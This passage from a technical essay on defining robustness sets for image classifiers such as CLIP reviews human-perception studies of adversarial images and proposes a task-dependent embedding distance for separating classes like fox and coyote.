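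Overall likeness, which NIGHTS measures, would allow some visible changes. However, a fox and a coyote in the same pose may look more alike than two foxes do, so the radius has to stay small. Sameness for a task would allow any change that preserves the required answer. Classification needs this criterion, which also makes the distance most like a classifier.

People don't always agree on an answer, even when the task is fixed. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images designed to lie between two categories, such as frog and turtle. People disagreed about these images, and took longer to answer when they disagreed more. Training a network on the group's answers raised its accuracy in predicting them by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. Some of the disagreement is therefore consistent within a person, not just guessing.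 A developer could accept any answer that many people give for such images, or leave them out of the set, as Tramèr and colleagues do with images in which people see no class.

### Small changes that shift people's choices

The choice of judgement matters even for very small pixel changes, because these can influence people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once and showed the altered pictures to 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attacks changed colour values by up to 32 levels. For comparison, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which kept their strength but destroyed their match with the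 picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment again with effect sizes and adds experiments with no time limit. In three of the added experiments, people saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. About 390 people took part in each. In the table, *Cohen's d* is the average effect divided by the spread of the results, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

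| Task | Viewing time | Largest change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the class | 63–71 ms | 32 levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes (d = 0.66) |
| Name the class, cat or dog | unlimited | large, as above | 13.5% errors, compared with 8.9% (d = 0.45) |
| Choose the more cat-like version, or similar | unlimited | 2 levels | a slight preference for the version the networks favoured (d = 0.18 to 0.20) |

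The large changes may have caused some of the errors by obscuring important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this in a separate test in which both available answers were wrong. People still chose the class the attack had aimed for more often than chance.

The side-by-side experiments give better evidence about small changes. In one, both versions came from the same picture, such as an omelette, but the researchers pushed one towards "cat" and the other towards another class. People's choices depended on which class the question named, so a general preference for the clearer image can't explain them. At two levels, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the attack hadn't used chose it 85.3% of the time.

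Researchers disagree about how far people and networks respond to the same features. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the labels networks gave to images such as television static and collages. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and available answers. They attribute much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. Their criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' comparisons of two versions of one photograph.

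People are still less fragile than CLIP. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to name the class of a single altered picture, the participants made few errors even at 16 levels. Most of these images therefore belong in the robustness set if it should contain every image that keeps its label. But if the set should exclude any change that influences people, it may have to exclude changes as small as two levels.

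The time allowed also affects which label counts as correct. Elsayed and colleagues treat the answer of a person with no time limit as the truth, so they count a hurried person's different answer as a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues found much stronger effects that hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which suggests that many of their images really had come to look like another animal. If so, a classifier that kept the original label for those images would be making an invariance error.

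### Sets that depend on the task

Addepalli and colleagues propose different requirements for different images in the same pixel ball. The model should give the label people would give, even if it differs from the original, and may give any answer if people can't assign a label. This is a sensible definition of a task-dependent set, but it requires human labels for images that nobody has seen. Their training method only approximates this definition, using LPIPS and the network's own answers.

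Tramèr and colleagues suggest starting from changes that developers already know to be irrelevant. In their toy task, the first number determines the true label and the second matches it only by accident, so developers could randomise the second number in training. A classifier that relied on the second number would then do no better than guessing, so the model would have to use the first and could no longer appear robust to changes of 0.99. Similarly, on MNIST, it was harder to train models to fit large pixel balls when training also included rotated and shifted digits. Developers can therefore treat a failure to learn as a sign that a radius is too large.

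CLIP could accept a description of the task in words. To separate foxes from coyotes, a developer might embed the two class sentences as t₁ and t₂ and measure only the movement that affects the choice between them:

d_task(x, x') = | (t₁ − t₂) · (φ(x) − φ(x')) |

where φ gives an image's embedding at length 1. This would ignore a change of background that moved the embedding in an unrelated direction. But it also measures exactly how much the gap between CLIP's two similarities has changed. If that gap is 0.03, a set with any smaller radius contains only images that CLIP still labels "fox", whatever people see in them. The distance would repeat CLIP's mistakes as a classifier, so a task-dependent set built this way would need its embeddings, or at least its checks, from somewhere else.
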